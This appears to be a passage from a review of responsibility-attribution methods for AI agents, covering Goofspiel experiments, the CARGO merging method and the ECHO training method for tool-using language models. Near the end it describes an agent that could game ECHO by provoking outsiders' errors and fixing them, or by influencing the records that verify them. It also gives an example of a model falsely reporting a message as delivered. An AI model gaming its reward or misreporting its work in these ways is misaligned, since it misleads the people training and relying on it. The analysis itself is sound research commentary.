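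The result also depends on how each agent is expected to move. When one agent walks towards two others and all of them make way, everyone's responsibility is negative if the norm is to hold one's course. If the norm is to move left, the same movements make some of them responsible for restricting the others.

### Dividing responsibility within a team

Measures that divide responsibility among several agents avoid giving every agent zero responsibility, but the division depends heavily on the definition of a cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each player starts with cards numbered from 1 to N. In each round, each player bids one card for a prize card, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. Two agents played by fixed rules against two opponents who chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers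 took 50 games that the agents had failed to win and searched exhaustively for changes to the agents' bids that would have made them win.

Even a trivial game's outcome can have many causes. In one five-round game, every player always bid the card that matched the prize, and it ended 0–0. The search found 19 combinations of a cause and the circumstances that make it a cause. Attribution methods that used little of this information assigned most responsibility to the first agent, while methods that used more of it shifted responsibility to the second.

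The changes of 50% to 112% reported earlier are the largest found in any game, so the typical change may be much smaller. Triantafyllou and colleagues chose the maximum to show how unfair an attribution could become. Each figure adds the changes in both agents' degrees of responsibility, each of which runs from 0 to 1. The size of the change also depends on which flaw one corrects. Removing superfluous contingencies changed the Chockler–Halpern degrees in only 1 of 250 games, but those degrees seemed the most sensitive of all to the other correction, which concerns actions that a player took on different information.

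The experiment shows that two designers with the same data could penalise different members of a team. It gives no evidence about whether a responsibility penalty changes behaviour, because no agent learned from these scores.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' correction for the determined assassin doesn't stop an agent from reducing its responsibility by causing the harm together with others. If four arsonists each start a fire that would destroy the forest on its own, all four would have to act differently to save it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/4. An agent that would lose 100 points for burning the forest alone loses 25 if it does so with three accomplices.

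### Which car should give way

CARGO, the motorway-merging method of Teng and colleagues, trains agents with a measure of responsibility, which it computes for each automated car in four steps.

1. For every action the car could take, a learned model generates eight possible futures, five time steps long, for each automated car on the road.
2. The tail risk of the action for a given car is the average cost of the worst two futures. Cost rises with collisions and with how soon a collision would happen at current speeds.
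3. A safe reference policy is built by multiplying the probability of each action under the car's present policy by e^(−tail risk) and rescaling.
4. Responsibility is the tail risk of the action taken minus the average tail risk under the reference policy. Negative values count as zero. The program does this separately for each car at risk, so making one car safer can't cancel out endangering another. It then adds the results, weighted by how strongly the responsible car influences each of the others, and averages them over the run.

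If an update to the policies would break a safety limit, CARGO corrects the update and requires cars with more responsibility to reduce their predicted risk by more. It doesn't subtract responsibility from the reward.

The 66% rise in success in dense traffic is from 18.7% to 31.0% of runs, and the 56% fall in crashes is from 10.7% to 4.7%. About 64% of CARGO's runs ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge. The 18.7% and 10.7% figures come from different methods, but CARGO beat both methods on both measures.

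Teng and colleagues removed CARGO's mechanisms one at a time to separate their effects. The next table shows the relevant versions. "Equal shares" keeps the safety correction but gives every car the same responsibility. "No correction" removes both the safety correction and the division of responsibility.

| Traffic | Version | Success | Crashes | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Full CARGO | 88.0% | 2.0% | 24.9 |
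| Light | Equal shares | 59.3% | 7.0% | 16.2 |
| Light | No correction | 86.0% | 7.7% | 23.0 |
| Medium | Full CARGO | 50.7% | 2.7% | 22.8 |
| Medium | Equal shares | 49.7% | 5.3% | 16.7 |
| Medium | No correction | 44.3% | 6.7% | 19.0 |
| Dense | Full CARGO | 31.0% | 4.7% | 22.0 |
| Dense | Equal shares | 13.0% | 6.7% | 13.9 |
| Dense | No correction | 11.0% | 14.3% | 17.4 |

Each row covers 300 test runs. Over all three densities there were 86 crashes with no correction, 57 with equal shares and 28 with full CARGO. So half of the reduction came from correcting the policies at all, and half from basing the correction on responsibility. In dense traffic, where the headline figures come from, the counts were 43, 20 and 14, and the six-crash difference between equal shares and full CARGO could easily be chance.

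Responsibility had a clearer effect on speed. With equal shares, every car slowed down, including those endangering nobody. The cars drove 6 to 9 m/s faster when shares were based on responsibility, and still crashed less.

CARGO also rewards a car for influencing others to do what helps the whole group, and this reward matters more than the responsibility term in dense traffic. When the reward was removed and the responsibility term kept, the crash rate rose to 19.3% and the success rate fell to 2.3%. The basic learning algorithm on which CARGO builds had a crash rate of only 11.0%. The headline gains therefore should not be credited to the responsibility term.

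The form of the penalty also matters. When Teng and colleagues replaced their correction with an ordinary safety penalty whose weight adjusts during training, the crash rate in light traffic rose to 22.7%, compared with 7.7% with no correction. A safety penalty shouldn't nearly triple the crash rate, so this version was probably badly tuned.

The reference policy has a flaw that the tests don't reveal. It is based on the car's existing behaviour, so a car that usually acts dangerously is held to a lower standard. Suppose a car has two actions, with tail risks of 2 and 0, and only the car itself is in danger. If it takes the dangerous action half the time, the reference policy takes it 12% of the time, and the car's responsibility for taking it is 1.76. If it takes the dangerous action 99% of the time, the reference policy takes it 93% of the time, and the responsibility is only 0.14. A fixed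 reference, like the braking policy for the rover, doesn't have this problem.

In principle, CARGO makes a car responsible for failing to act. If slowing down would have lowered the risk to a second automated car, failing to slow down counts as excess risk. But the sum covers only automated cars, so the definition seems to give a car little or no responsibility if it swerves and makes two human drivers hit each other. The program also leaves out automated cars when it detects no influence on them from the responsible car. In a separate test with three cars, it found the real influences over 90% of the time, even when they were weak, but it also reported a nonexistent influence up to 68% of the time. It is therefore more likely to attribute danger to a car that didn't cause it than to miss danger the car did cause.

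It is also unclear whether unequal shares help because they reflect each agent's responsibility. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides a common penalty among agents regardless of who caused the problem. Its method adjusts the shares during training to maximise the agents' total reward. If two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor and one has an urgent package, the other gets the larger share of the penalty and learns to give way. In four simulated tasks with 3 to 400 agents, learned shares raised total reward by up to 29% over equal shares and over separate weights for each agent.

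So unequal shares can improve results even when they have nothing to do with blame. Comparing CARGO with shares learned by Cao and colleagues' method would show how much the causal part contributes. The two methods can also assign the burden to different robots. If the robot with the urgent package drove into the corridor recklessly, a responsibility measure would penalise that robot, while the learned shares could still put the burden on the other one.

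### Errors passed from one step to the next

In a long task, the other possible cause of an outcome can be something the same agent did a few steps earlier. In *Of Errors and Echoes*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train language models that complete tasks by calling tools, such as a shop's ordering system. Their method, ECHO, sorts an agent's steps into four kinds of event. In their example, a customer wants item A and insists on paying by gift card.

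- **New error:** the agent selects item B, although the request was clear.
- **Inherited consequence:** it checks the stock of item B before anything has revealed the mistake.
- **Missed correction:** the system shows that the item is wrong, and the agent carries on with it.
- **Successful correction:** the agent switches back to item A, and the system confirms the change.

If the agent then pays by credit card, it makes another new error. ECHO penalises new errors and missed corrections, rewards successful corrections, and neither penalises nor rewards inherited consequences.

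A second language model with fixed parameters acts as the judge. It first reads the whole record and proposes events. Then, in separate requests, it judges up to eight steps ex ante, using only what the agent could see at the time. Two of the eight are steps it did not propose, included to check for errors it missed. The judge uses hindsight only to find steps worth judging and to trace their effects.

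Diao and colleagues also check the judge against human annotators. They use a category of judgement in training only if they can be confident that its error rate is at most 10%. With the minimum of 50 checked examples, their stated rule allows no errors.

The steps responsible for a consequence share its penalty equally. For example, selecting the wrong item and ignoring the warning each carry half of a single penalty. An agent that repairs its own error can earn back at most half of the penalty for making it, so it can't gain by causing errors and fixing them.

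They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each scored highest among models of its size on five of six benchmarks. It is more useful to compare them with the same models trained in simpler ways. The table gives the larger model's scores on τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service tasks, and BFCL-v3, which tests calling functions over several turns.

| Training | Customer service | Function calling |
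|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 28.9% |
| Reward for the final result only | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Final reward and the best simple penalty | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| ECHO | 40.6% | 49.2% |

The simple penalties that worked best were penalising the first error in the customer-service tasks and penalising every error in function calling. They produced 6.7 points of the 9.5-point gain over the final reward in customer service, and half the gain in function calling. Working out responsibility added the rest, 2.8 points in customer service and 4.4 in function calling. Diao and colleagues removed parts of ECHO one at a time and found that the judgement based on what the agent could see at the time mattered most, and the limit on credit for repairs mattered least.

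This is better evidence of changed behaviour than the judge's score would be, because the benchmarks check the results independently. However, they measure completed tasks, not harm to anyone. Diao and colleagues illustrate the change with pairs of runs. In one pair, the untrained model turns on a phone's mobile service after a message fails and then reports the message as delivered, while the trained model sends it again.

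Diao and colleagues acknowledge that dividing penalties equally is a convention. When a task fails after two errors, we can't tell from the record whether either error alone would have caused the failure or both were needed.

They also show that the limit on repair credit doesn't guarantee fewer errors. The same network produces the errors and the repairs, so training that makes repairs more likely can also make errors more likely. In their small mathematical example, with the settings used in the experiments, training makes errors more likely if a change to the network raises the chance of a repair more than four times as fast as the chance of an error.

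ECHO counts it as a missed correction if an agent leaves alone an error it can see and fix, even when a tool or a user caused the error. ECHO limits repair credit only for the agent's own errors, so the agent gets more credit for repairing an outsider's error than its own. This gives an agent a reason to provoke failures elsewhere and then fix them, if it can. To guard against this, ECHO gives credit for repairing an outsider's error only when records from the environment confirm that the error came from outside. This protection works only as long as the agent can't influence those records.
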